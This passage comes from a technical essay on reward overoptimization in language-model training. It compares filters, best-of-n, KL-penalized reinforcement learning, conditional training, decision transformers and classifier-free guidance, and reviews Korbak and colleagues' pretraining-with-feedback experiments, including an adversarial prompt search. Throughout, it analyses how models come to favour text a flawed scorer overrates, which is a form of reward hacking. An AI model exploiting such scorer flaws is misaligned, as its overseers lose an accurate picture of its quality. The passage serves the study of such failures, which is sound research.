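| Procedure | Setting | Probability of the flawed text |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | threshold 0.5 | one in a million |
| Filter | threshold 0.995 | 100% |
| Best-of-n | n = 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Best-of-n | n = 1,000,000 | 63% |
| KL-penalized reward | β = 0.01 | about three in a million |
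| KL-penalized reward | β = 0.001 | 2% |
| KL-penalized reward | β = 0.00072 | about 50% |
| KL-penalized reward | β = 0.0005 | 99.8% |
| Pure maximization | – | 100% |

Reinforcement learning is nearly harmless here at β = 0.01 but nearly as bad as pure maximization at β = 0.0005. Most of the change happens between 0.001 and 0.0005, so halving the penalty could turn a rare problem into almost all of the model's output. The right value of β also depends on the scale of the scores. If the scorer gave 99 and 100 instead of 0.99 and 1.0, the odds would be even at β = 0.07. Filters and best-of-n depend only on how the texts rank, so multiplying all the scores by 100 would not affect them as long as the filter's threshold was multiplied too.

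Filters are rarely dangerous in practice, partly because pretraining needs a lot of text, which keeps q well above zero. Nobody would choose the filter's second threshold by accident, because it would discard 999,999 of every million texts and leave almost nothing to train on. Even the strictest filter that Welbl and colleagues used kept 22% of the documents. Reinforcement learning generates its own text, so the developer wouldn't notice a similar shortage. A filter can also only select from existing texts. A collection of 100,000 documents would have about a 90% chance of not containing this flawed text, whereas a language model gives every possible text at least some small probability.

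### When stricter selection stops helping

The scorer in the example has only one flaw. A real scorer makes errors of all sizes, and how much a stricter threshold helps depends on how common the very large errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as X + V, where V is a text's true value and X is the scorer's error. They study how E[V | X + V ≥ t], the average true value of the texts that pass, changes as the threshold t rises without limit.

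The answer depends on the tail of the error X. An error has a heavy tail if the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential decay, as it does for stock market returns. A normal distribution (the bell curve) has a light tail.

Theorems 5 and 6 both assume that X and V are independent and that V has a finite average. Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors. If very large errors are sufficiently more common than very large true values, the average true value of the passing texts returns to its unfiltered level as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Theorem 6 covers errors whose tail shrinks faster than any exponential. If V has no upper limit, the average true value of the passing texts grows without limit as the threshold rises.

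Suppose a text's score is its true value plus an error, and the threshold is 10. A text with a true value of 2 needs an error of at least 8 to pass, and a worthless text needs an error of at least 10. If errors follow a standard normal distribution, an error above 8 is about 80 million times as likely as one above 10, so a text's chance of passing depends heavily on its true value. If errors are instead heavy-tailed and exceed any number x above 1 with probability 1/x², the better text is only 1.56 times as likely to pass, and at a threshold of 100 it is only 1.04 times as likely. Almost every text that passes then does so because of a large error, so passing is hardly any evidence of quality.

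If true value follows a standard normal distribution, which has an average of zero, the average true value of the texts that pass is as follows.

| Share of texts kept | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.01% | 2.8 | 0.02 |

When the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, a moderate filter helps, but a strict one loses the gain. This calculation involves no training on a reward and no search for the scorer's weaknesses, so selection alone can produce overoptimization. Khalaf and colleagues compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same effect in robotics, when researchers picked the best of many candidate movements.

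Kwa and colleagues reach matching results for KL-penalized training. If errors are independent and light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the true value of the optimal model without limit (Theorem 4). If scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model (Theorems 1 and 3), by very rarely producing an extremely overrated text.

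With the heavy-tailed scorer from the table, texts that score above a million come up about once in a trillion. A model that wrote one of them once in 100,000 outputs would raise its average score by about 20. Its true value would hardly change, since 99,999 outputs in 100,000 would be the same as before. The KL penalty would be only 0.00015 nats, because it depends on the average change, which a huge increase in something very rare barely affects. A filter can't do this, because it raises the probability of every text it keeps by the same factor. To make those texts ten million times as common, it would have to discard at least 9,999,999 texts out of every ten million, which is a KL divergence of 16 nats or more.

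It's less clear that real scorers behave like this. Kwa and colleagues tested the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and the rewards looked roughly normally distributed. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the evidence was ambiguous. They also ran an automatic search for strings with very high rewards. The best string it found was so improbable that a model producing it 1% of the time would be about 13 nats away from the original model. That change would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is good evidence against the catastrophic case for this one reward model, though a better search might find worse strings.

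A score with a maximum also rules out the catastrophic case, because a few freak outputs can't give a model a huge average score. Perspective's toxicity scores, for example, always lie between 0 and 1. But a maximum doesn't prevent the failure in the one-in-a-million example, where all scores were between 0.99 and 1.

### Errors that depend on the text

Theorems 4, 5 and 6 all assume that the scorer's error is independent of a text's true value, so the scorer is as likely to make a given error on a good text as on a bad one. Kwa and colleagues say this assumption seems to be false in practice.

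A safety scorer's error can hardly be independent of how safe the text is. Suppose that the scorer and a perfect judge both rate safety from 0 to 1. A perfectly safe text can't be overrated, because there is no higher score to give it. If a text scores 1.0 with an error of 0.9, its true safety must be 0.1, so only a very harmful text can be overrated by that much. Perspective's low toxicity score for a Hindi insult is an example of a harmful text being overrated for safety.

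When a scorer's errors are not independent of true value, light tails no longer guarantee success. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true value follows a standard normal distribution and the scorer is exactly right about every text with a true value below −1 or above 1. For texts in between, it makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But at very high scores, mediocre texts with large errors far outnumber texts whose true value is that high. The paper gives the average true value as zero in the limit. It should be 1, because mediocre texts near the upper edge need slightly smaller errors to reach a high score, but in either case selecting for higher scores eventually stops improving true value.

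Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence also explains the experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which the gold score fell as the proxy score rose. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, and light-tailed independent errors should not cause such a fall. A model pushed toward high error may be producing features that people actively dislike.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the tail of the error determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the proxy further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, then dropped the assumption that true value and error are independent, for two cases. In the first, the two are jointly normal and true value varies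 more than error. Selecting for a higher score then keeps raising the true value, whatever their correlation. If the error has half the variance of the true value and is uncorrelated with it, each extra point of score adds about two thirds of a point of true value on average.

In the other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the true value is smallest. Stricter selection then drives the true value of the selected text down to its minimum, well below the average for unfiltered text. For one choice of settings, raising the threshold tenfold cuts the true value to a hundredth of what it was. Selection is therefore harmful in this case, whereas with independent heavy-tailed errors it only wastes effort.

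Majka and El-Mhamdi model optimization as conditioning on a high proxy value, as Theorems 5 and 6 do. Maier and colleagues do the same, but condition on the best-scoring trained models instead of the best-scoring texts. They conclude that the harmful regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because nobody can measure the tail of an error when the true goal has no exact definition. This conclusion goes further than the theorems, which cover particular families of distributions, and the measurements of Starling are evidence against it. Their worry is better supported by the failure of independence, which is almost certain for safety scores, than by heavy tails, which nobody has yet shown in a reward model.

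### A pass mark and a margin

Theorists can model maximization as conditioning, and conditioning is also a form of maximization. If a reward of 1 for every text that passes and 0 for every text that fails replaces the score, and the KL penalty stays, the optimum multiplies each passing text's probability by exp(1/β), keeps each failing text's probability the same, and then rescales them all to sum to 1. As β approaches zero, the failing texts' probabilities go to zero and each passing text's probability approaches p(x)/q, which is its probability under the filter.

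So filtering, best-of-n and penalized reinforcement learning lie on a continuous range, and q, n and β determine how far along it a developer goes. To that extent, conditioning on a high score is a weak form of maximization. But a filter differs in kind from an ordinary reward because it ignores how far a text clears the threshold, as does the satisficing that Dearnaley proposed. That difference decides the outcome in the one-in-a-million example, where the flawed text beats ordinary text by only 0.01.

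Much of the protection that Dearnaley hopes to get from "good enough" labels therefore comes from the pass mark, which a developer could also build into a reward. The penalty would still matter. Without it, every distribution over passing texts earns the maximum reward, including one that contains only the flawed text, so the objective doesn't favor the original mix. The simplest policy-gradient method would probably not end up producing only the flawed text, because its updates are proportional to how common a reply already is and so favor common passing replies over rare ones, but that protection comes from the training method rather than the objective.

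A pass mark protects much less when good texts are rare. Suppose a model attempts a hard task, and one attempt in 10,000 is a real success while one in 1,000 is a failure that the scorer wrongly passes. A filter that keeps every passing attempt keeps ten false successes for each real one, so about 91% of its training data is flawed. The filter has removed only the attempts that were obviously wrong. Byrnes was worried about abilities that nobody can demonstrate. For those, q is tiny, so a filter's ceiling of 1/q offers almost no protection. If a developer trains on the passing attempts and then filters the new model's outputs, the ceiling applies again in each round, relative to a base distribution that already contains the scorer's mistakes.

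## What does a model produce when asked for "good" text?

Filtering makes its selection before training starts. Conditional training, which did best overall in Korbak and colleagues' comparison, keeps every text, and the selection happens only when somebody uses the model and starts it off with the "good" token. Bayes' rule gives the distribution that a perfectly trained model then writes from:

p(x | good) = p(x) · p(good | x) / p(good).

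Here p(x) is how common text x is in the training data, p(good | x) is the probability that the scorer labels x "good", and p(good) is the share of all text that carries the label.

If a scorer always gives the same text the same label, p(good | x) is 1 for texts that pass the threshold and 0 for the rest. The formula and its ceiling are then the same as a filter's, with p(good) in place of q, so no text can become more than 1/p(good) times as common. If the scorer labels 90% of the text "good", this ceiling is only 1.11 times.

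### What the token means

The token stands for whatever text the scorer labeled good, including any insults it missed. But a real network learns a pattern from the labels rather than memorizing every one, and that pattern might correct some of the scorer's mistakes or extend them to new cases.

The base distribution p(x) also affects every output. Suppose a scorer passes 95% of harmless sentences and 5% of abusive ones, so that the "good" token divides the odds of abuse by 19. After a neutral prompt, where 1% of the continuations would have been abusive, the token lowers the rate to about 0.05%. After a prompt copied from a hostile argument, where 90% would have been abusive, the rate is still 32%. Pure reward maximization would not depend on how common each continuation was. The base distribution therefore keeps strange texts that happen to score well rare, but it also lets through ordinary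 bad behavior wherever that behavior is common.

### Asking for a number

The idea of asking a model for a good result comes from research on agents that play games and control robots. Standard reinforcement learning predicts rewards and looks for actions that lead to high ones. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed making the reward an input. The agent receives a command such as "get lots of reward within at most so much time" and learns from past runs which actions went with which results. A companion paper, *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019), turned this into a practical algorithm that beat some traditional methods on some tasks.

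Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) did the same in *Decision Transformer* with the kind of network that language models use. They wrote each recorded run as a sequence of situations and actions, and put before each situation the return, which is the total reward the agent collected from then on. The model learned to predict the next action. This is conditional training with a number in place of the word "good". To use the model, somebody states a target return, and the software subtracts each reward from the target as it comes in.

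In one test of the decision transformer, an agent had to pick up a key in the first room to open a door two rooms later. Random actions succeeded 3% of the time. After training on 10,000 random runs, the decision transformer succeeded 95% of the time when asked for success, and so did a model that imitated only the successful runs. Conditioning and filtering therefore performed equally well, as the formula predicts. Their results differed on the Atari game Breakout, where training data was scarce. On a scale where a professional player gets 100, the decision transformer scored 268, a model that imitated the best 10% of the data scored 29, and one that imitated everything scored 139. The filter had discarded too much data, while the decision transformer could still learn how the game works from the poor runs.

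Chen and colleagues also made a conjecture similar to Dearnaley's argument, four years before he wrote. Rival methods learn to estimate how much reward each action will bring, then choose the actions with the highest estimates, which exploits any errors in them. The decision transformer doesn't maximize a learned estimate, which may be why it worked without the safeguards those methods need. But the conjecture covers only errors in the estimates, and the returns in these experiments were the games' real scores. If the scorer were flawed, some high returns would come from overrated behavior, and asking for a high return would produce more of that behavior.

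### Luck and skill

Even correct returns can mislead. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) uses Bayes' rule to show that the probability of an ideal model taking an action is proportional to how often the action appears in the data multiplied by how often the requested return followed it.

Suppose one action always returns 0.99, while another returns 1 once in 100 tries and otherwise 0. The data contains both actions equally often. If a user asks for a return of 1, the model chooses the second action every time, because only that action has ever returned 1, and its average return is 0.01. Here the user could fix the problem by asking for 0.99.

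In another of the paper's examples, no request gets the model to choose the better action reliably. One action succeeds 99% of the time but makes up only 1% of the data, and the other succeeds 1% of the time but makes up 99%, so each accounts for half of the recorded successes. However much data it is trained on, a model asked for success picks each action half the time and succeeds in 50% of its attempts, while always picking the first action would succeed in 99%.

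Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, trained a decision transformer on a similar gambling game, in which one action always pays 1 and the others lose on average. The model averaged −0.02 at best. They then grouped runs by what the agent did and labeled each run with its group's average return, which cancels out the luck. The model trained on these labels averaged 1.0.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a guarantee for cases where luck plays little part. Let H be the number of steps in a run, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Let ε be the largest chance that a step turns out differently from usual, and let α be the smallest share of runs, from any starting point, that achieved the requested return. If the target falls by each reward received, the average return is below the request by at most

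ε · (1/α + 2) · H².

If a task has ten steps, ε is one in 1,000 and 10% of the runs achieved the requested return, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only one run in 1,000 achieved it, the limit is 100, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the possible 10. Luck can explain a larger share of the runs that achieved a return when that return is rarer. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl and Szehr, 2025) likewise shows that agents trained to follow such commands behave nearly optimally if their environment is close enough to deterministic.

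Models conditioned on return have trouble when good results are rare in the data, even if the task involves no chance. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task of H steps in which such a model needs about 10^(H/2) recorded runs to learn the better first move, or ten billion runs when H is 20. Methods that learn the value of individual steps do not need to see a whole good run. In a navigation experiment, a ring of penalties surrounded the goal and the data came from a random walk, so hardly any run ended with a positive total. Models conditioned on return never learned to achieve a positive total.

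Luck can affect a label that depends on which person did the rating or on what happened after an action, but not one from a scorer that always gives the same text the same score. Suppose an agent deletes files without checking for a backup in 10% of its runs, and in 90% of those runs nobody loses anything. If the "good" label means that no harm followed, and careful runs never cause harm, the "good" token lowers the share of reckless runs only from 10% to about 9%. Averaging over similar runs, as Paster and colleagues do, would expose the recklessness, but not a text that the scorer overrates every time, because the average would be too high as well.

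### Requests beyond the data

"Good" is the best a user can ask for when a model has only two labels, but if the model accepts numeric scores, the user can ask for a score that no training example had. Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero for such a score, so the output depends entirely on how the network extrapolates.

On the Atari game Seaquest, the decision transformer achieved higher returns than any in its data when asked to. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that a simpler network, RvS, was less reliable. Its performance rose with the target return until the target reached about the highest return in the data. Beyond that point, its performance dropped sharply on a simulated walking task where most of the recorded runs were poor.

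The decision transformer's performance held steady on the same data. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that it could ignore a target it had never seen because the target was a separate token. When they tested this by merging the target with the description of the situation, the model also failed on high targets. So its reliability seems to have come from ignoring impossible targets. To fix the failures, they added random amounts to the returns of the best runs during training but kept the actions the same, which teaches a network to respond to extreme targets with the best behavior it has seen.

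*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) describes a compromise between a fixed label and an extreme target. The model predicts how likely each return is from the current situation. The software then multiplies each return's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the return, and samples one from the reweighted probabilities as the model's target. The factor is about 22,000 times as large at the top of the range as at the bottom, the same as under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 and scores between 0 and 1. Because the predicted probabilities still affect the choice, the target is usually high but plausible. Using this method, one model trained on 41 Atari games reached 126% of human performance, while the runs it learned from averaged 101%.

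Requests that stay within the data have a different limit. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that a model asked for a recorded return can do no better than the best recorded run. In their example, three runs earned 75, 80 and 81. A model asked for 81 repeats the best run, although it would earn more by taking that run's first action and then switching to another run's later actions. They propose asking at every step for the highest return any recorded run achieved from the same situation, and prove that this does at least as well as the usual method.

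The proof assumes that the recorded returns are correct. If a flawed safety scorer produced them, choosing the highest return at every step would favor runs that the scorer had overrated. The method improves the results of conditioning by adding a small maximization, so it has some of maximization's risks.

### Turning up the label

Users can also strengthen a two-valued label without changing the model. The technique is called classifier-free guidance, and it comes from image generators. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied it to language models, with the prompt in the role of the label. For a "good" token, the aim is to sample from a distribution proportional to

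p(x) · p(good | x)^w,

where w is the guidance strength. At w = 0 the label has no effect, w = 1 is ordinary conditioning, and higher values exaggerate the label.

This is the formula for KL-penalized reward maximization, with the logarithm of p(good | x) as the reward and β equal to 1/w. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) use this connection in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* to improve agents without reinforcement learning. They train a model once to imitate labelled data, then adjust w when they run it.

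The one-in-a-million example shows how much the setting w matters. Suppose the flawed text always gets the "good" label, while ordinary text gets it with some probability p below 1, perhaps because the raters disagree. The odds of the flawed text are then its original odds times (1/p)^w. If p is 0.99, the odds become even when w is about 1,375, or log(1,000,000) / log(1/0.99).

| Guidance strength w | Flawed text if p = 0.99 | Flawed text if p = 0.5 | Flawed text if p = 0.1 |
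|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 10 in a million |
| 1.5 | 1 in a million | 3 in a million | 32 in a million |
| 5 | 1 in a million | 32 in a million | 9% |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 51% | almost 100% |
| 1,375 | 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Nobody uses a strength of 1,375; Sanchez and colleagues mostly used 1.5, and 5 in one demonstration. Those settings are harmless here if nearly all ordinary text gets the label. But if only 10% of ordinary text gets it, a strength of 5 makes the flawed text 90,000 times as common as it was in the data. A demanding standard for "good" therefore lets guidance amplify a flaw much more, even though it seems more cautious.

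If the label is strictly 0 or 1 for each text, w should make no difference, because 1 to any power is 1. Frans and colleagues used such a label in some of their experiments and noticed that changing w still affected performance. This is probably because the network learns only an approximation of the label, with values between 0 and 1, and guidance amplifies that approximation. In that case, Chen and colleagues' conjecture no longer applies, because the procedure pushes up a learned estimate, including its errors.

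The approximation can also exceed the ceiling. In practice the software replaces p(good | x) with the ratio of the model's probabilities for x with and without the token. Under Bayes' rule this ratio can't exceed 1/p(good), but the two learned distributions may not obey the rule. Suppose half of all text is "good", so the ratio should never exceed 2, but the model wrongly gives one phrase a probability of one in a million with the token and one in a billion without it. The ratio is then 1,000, and at a strength of 5 that phrase would crowd out almost everything else.

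Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, work out exactly what happens when the unlabelled distribution is a crude approximation. In their simplest case, the labelled data forms two bell curves centered on −3 and 3, and the unlabelled model has learned just one, centered on 0. At a guidance strength of 3, about half of the samples are more than 8 away from zero, compared with fewer than one in a million of the labelled examples. Guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes the labelled data and concentrates the samples around one point, though the researchers prove a limit on the concentration. They saw both effects in large image generators.

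The simple formula only roughly describes such cases. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) proved in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that two standard ways of sampling from image generators do not produce exactly the sharpened distribution.

In experiments with language models and robots, guidance improved results at moderate strengths but worsened them at high ones. At a strength of 1.5, it raised a small Llama model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 74% to 81%. Sanchez and colleagues found that low strengths also improved accuracy on math problems that models solved step by step. At high strengths, most answers still had the right format, but fewer of them were correct. This resembles overoptimization, although nobody had trained the models on a reward for format.

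*π\*0.6* (2025), which describes a robot controller trained with a two-valued label for better-than-expected actions, warns that strong guidance can push actions to the extremes of their range and make the robot aggressive. In *PrefPI*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to get beyond a robot's usual behavior by combining guidance with repeated rounds in which a user picked the preferred runs and the model trained on them. With 150 judged runs, a real robot arm went from lifting an object 10.7 cm to 19.8 cm and still completed its task more than 90% of the time. In simulation, more aggressive steering lowered the success rate by 20% to 30%.

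One safeguard, described in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), is guidance with a plausibility threshold. This excludes any token to which the model gives a very low probability under the ordinary prompt, however strongly the token fits the instruction. A rule like this would block the misjudged phrase above but not a common insult that the scorer had labelled "good".

Dearnaley's claim that labelled pretraining is safer than reward maximization therefore holds best for a binary label that applies to much of the text and is used at a strength of w = 1. But Maini and colleagues already go beyond plain conditioning by discarding half of the candidate continuations at each step, and anyone who can run a conditionally trained model and see its token probabilities can raise w without retraining it.

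## What did the first comparison of pretraining with human feedback show?

The formulas for filters and control tokens describe perfectly trained models. In 2023, when developers usually added human feedback only after pretraining, Korbak and colleagues tested how real networks behave. They pretrained small language models with six objectives, one of which ignored the safety signal. They compared how often the finished models wrote unwanted text and how much ability they lost under each objective. Conditional training did best overall, and Dearnaley later built on the study in his case against rewards. The study supports that case less strongly than it appears to, because the team graded the models with the same scorers that had guided their training.

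### Three tasks and their scorers

Every model used the architecture of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI design with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, the best amount for a model of that size according to the scaling laws of the time. The training text for two of the tasks came from 1.95 million documents in the Pile, an open collection of varied writing, and the text for the third came from 1.5 million Python files on GitHub.

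The toxicity task used Detoxify, whose score is the estimated probability that a text is toxic. The personal data task used Scrubadub, which looks for patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers and also tries to recognize the names of people, places and organizations. Its score was the number of items found per character. The third task was to follow PEP 8, the style guide for Python code, and its score was the number of violations per character found by an automatic checker. The paper calls all three numbers misalignment scores, so lower is better, and the reward is the negative of the score.

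Some of these scorers are better proxies than others. The style checker comes very close to applying the style rules themselves. But Scrubadub counts "Paris" in a history article as personal data, and a pattern-based tool can easily miss an email address spelled out in words.

### The six objectives

In the formulas below, x is a document, x₁, x₂ and so on are its sentences (or lines of code), R is the reward for a sentence, and π is the probability the model assigns. Training maximizes each expression over the whole dataset.

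Ordinary pretraining maximizes log π(x), the logarithm of the probability of the document.

Filtering does the same for some documents and ignores the rest:

log π(x) if the average reward of the document's sentences is above t, and 0 otherwise.

The team kept the best-scoring quarter of the documents and trained on them four times, so the filtered models processed as many tokens as the others.

Conditional training, with c as the control token before each sentence, maximizes

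log π(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …).

The model therefore learns to predict the labels as well as the text. Only about the safest 5% of sentences got the "good" label, so most sentences labelled "bad" were harmless. The team left 1% of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved the model's general ability.

Conditioning on the labels was thus a stronger form of selection than filtering. Keeping a quarter of the documents can make a flawed document at most four times as common, while conditioning on a label that covers 5% of sentences can make a flawed sentence up to 20 times as common. The filter was also applied to whole documents, and the labels to individual sentences. Korbak calls this an "unfortunate mismatch" and explains that filtering by sentence would have made it harder to generate full documents.

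Unlikelihood training treats good sentences as ordinary pretraining does, but pushes down the probability of every token in a bad one:

sum over good sentences of log π(sentence) + α · sum over tokens in bad sentences of log(1 − π(token)).

Each probability here depends on the text that came before, and α sets the strength of the penalty. This is the only one of the six objectives that directly penalizes the model for predicting the training text. It also penalizes harmless words in a sentence that scores badly.

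Reward-weighted regression trains on everything but gives some sentences more weight than others:

sum over sentences of log π(sentence) · exp(R/β).

For a perfect model, the optimal probability of a sentence in its context is proportional to its original probability times exp(R/β). KL-penalized reward maximization has the same formula, so in theory one pass over a fixed dataset can reach the same result as reinforcement learning with that penalty.

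Advantage-weighted regression replaces the reward with the advantage, R − V, where V is the model's own running estimate of the reward that the sentence will get:

α · sum over tokens of log π(token) · exp((R − V)/β) − (1 − α) · sum over tokens of (V − R)².

The second sum trains the estimate. A token gets less weight if the sentence's reward is lower than the estimate based on the text so far. Once a sentence is obviously toxic, the estimate is close to the reward, so the remaining tokens get nearly full weight.

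### Which objectives worked

The team graded each model by having it write 4,096 short texts without a prompt and averaging their misalignment scores. On toxicity, ordinary pretraining scored 0.0141 and conditional training 0.0011, a 13-fold reduction. The scores for conditional training and filtering kept falling throughout training, with no clear sign of leveling off.

The main measure of ability was KL divergence from GPT-3, a far larger OpenAI model. A smaller divergence was taken to mean a more capable model. On toxicity, conditional training had both the lowest misalignment score and the smallest divergence of the five objectives that used feedback. On the other two tasks, personal data and Python style, none of the other four beat it on both measures. Filtering was best or second best at reducing unwanted text on every task, and it beat conditional training at this on Python style.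 But it had a larger divergence than any other method on both personal data and Python style. Unlikelihood training lowered the misalignment score a lot on toxicity but only slightly on the other tasks.

The two reward-weighted methods did badly, lowering the misalignment scores only slightly while moving the models significantly further from GPT-3. One likely reason for the small gains is that they used the signal weakly. On toxicity, the reward lies between −1 and 0, and the team set β to 1 in reward-weighted regression, so the most toxic sentence gets a weight of exp(−1), or 37% of the weight of a perfectly clean one. Even a perfectly trained model would make that sentence only 2.7 times rarer relative to clean text. On personal data, β was 10, so a sentence with one detected item every 20 characters kept 99.5% of its weight, which is almost the same as ordinary pretraining. The team had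 picked these values after trying several, so stronger weighting presumably had drawbacks too.

Fewer training updates may also have contributed to the lost ability. For toxicity, the team trained both reward-weighted models with batches 16 times as large as those for the other objectives, so the same number of tokens gave one sixteenth as many updates. On personal data, all six models used the same batch size, and most of the gap disappeared on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests for which the team fine-tuned each model.

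| Objective | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A network with no pretraining averaged 53.4, so the reward-weighted toxicity model had learned little that helped on these tests. The poor results are stronger evidence about these settings than about rewards in general.

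The study also tested the coding models on HumanEval, in which a program checks whether a model's code solves each problem. Every objective that used feedback did worse than ordinary pretraining, except that filtering matched it when a model had 100 attempts at each problem. Conditional training did no better than filtering or the reward-weighted methods. HumanEval is the study's closest thing to an independent check on quality, and the models that wrote tidier code generally solved fewer problems. But a style checker isn't meant to detect wrong answers, so the lower scores reflect a loss of ability and aren't evidence that the models were exploiting the checker.

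### Ten rounds of adversarial prompts

The team also tested how the models responded to prompts chosen to elicit misaligned responses. They started with a pool of prompts, many of them written by people, and rated each one by the average misalignment score of 512 responses to it. In each of ten rounds, software picked four prompts, strongly favoring those with the highest scores, and showed them to InstructGPT, another OpenAI model, which wrote 20 more. The team repeated this procedure ten times for each model and task.

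Conditional training and filtering were generally the most robust methods. On toxicity and personal data, the conditionally trained models scored lower after ten rounds than the ordinary models after one. Unlikelihood was the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal data. For every objective that used feedback, however, the scores were still rising when the rounds ended, so the limit on how badly these models could behave is unknown.

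Some prompts also produced worse results than the averages suggest. Responses to the most effective toxicity prompt had an average score of 0.96 for the ordinary model and 0.16 for the conditional model. On personal data, however, the conditional model's worst prompt, a list of email addresses, scored 0.058, compared with 0.036 for the ordinary model's worst prompt. Bayes' rule predicts this kind of weakness, because a "good" token has little effect when the prompt makes unwanted text very likely.

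This search looked for prompts that led a model to write text the scorer flagged, so it could find weaknesses in the models but not in Detoxify or Scrubadub. If a prompt led a model to write insults that Detoxify rated as clean, the search would have counted it as a failed attack and seldom picked it again.

### Feedback throughout, or only at the end

The team compared using feedback throughout pretraining with the usual practice of adding it afterwards. They took models that had completed 50% or 90% of ordinary pretraining and trained them on the remaining tokens with the objectives that used feedback.

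The paper is inconsistent about how many tokens that was. For the longer run, it gives 1.66 billion, rounded elsewhere to 1.6 billion. For the shorter run, it gives 300 million in one place, 330 million in its figures, and 3.3 billion in the sentence that reports the result. The 3.3 billion must be a mistake for 330 million, since 3.3 billion is the entire training budget. The team's forum post also gives 330 million.

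| When the model trained with feedback | Misalignment score, personal data |
|---|---|
| All 3.32 billion tokens | 0.0013 |
| Last 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| Last 330 million | 0.0023 |

The paper describes pretraining with feedback as two to three times as effective as the shortest fine-tuning run, but these scores differ by a factor of only 1.8. The difference was larger under adversarial prompting. On personal data, the model pretrained with feedback throughout degraded to a fine-tuned model's first-round score only after ten rounds.

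The cause of the gap is hard to determine because the models that started later also received less feedback. The paper concludes that alignment depends closely on the quantity of feedback. In the forum post, Korbak and colleagues suggest that timing matters because learning good behavior is easier than forgetting bad behavior, but they admit that they have no strong evidence for this. They also compared toxicity in two models, one trained with labels only in the first half of training and the other only in the second. Both models received the same amount of feedback, but the first finished training on unlabelled text and the second on labelled text.

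Fine-tuning was also at a disadvantage because an ordinary model has never seen the control tokens. Adding them made the model noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning, almost a third of the shorter run.

Later work suggests that starting as early as possible isn't always best. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, kept the data sources fixed and started safety measures after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. With ordinary text generation, the later starts often gave the most robust models. Starting at 0% was better when the software steered the model toward safe text during generation.

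### The missing gold score

None of these numbers can show overoptimization, because no independent judge rated the outputs. Suppose one model writes only harmless text and another writes, in 5% of its outputs, an insult that Detoxify doesn't detect. If Detoxify gives all of these texts a score of 0.001, both models have an average misalignment score of 0.001. Korbak and colleagues measured only this proxy score. They also used it, together with the divergence from GPT-3, to choose the thresholds and the values of α and β, so the choice of settings also favored outputs with good scores.

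Most of the improvement is still probably real. Detoxify classifies most text correctly, and conditioning on a label limits how much the model can amplify its mistakes. If Detoxify misses an insult in one of every 10,000 training sentences, a perfectly trained model starting from the "good" token would write such insults at most once in 500 sentences. The team's sampling method could raise this rate slightly, since it favored the most probable words.

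Human ratings of filtered models support the same conclusion. Welbl and colleagues also graded their models with Perspective, the scorer that had filtered the data, but they then had at least three people judge each text. The raters also found less toxicity in the filtered models' outputs, and their ratings put the methods in roughly the same order as Perspective's scores. For instance, when the prompts were tweets in African-American English, raters judged 11% of the ordinary model's continuations toxic, compared with 2% for the most strictly filtered model. These figures come from only 100 samples per model, but they show no sign that filtering lowered Perspective's scores without making the text less toxic.

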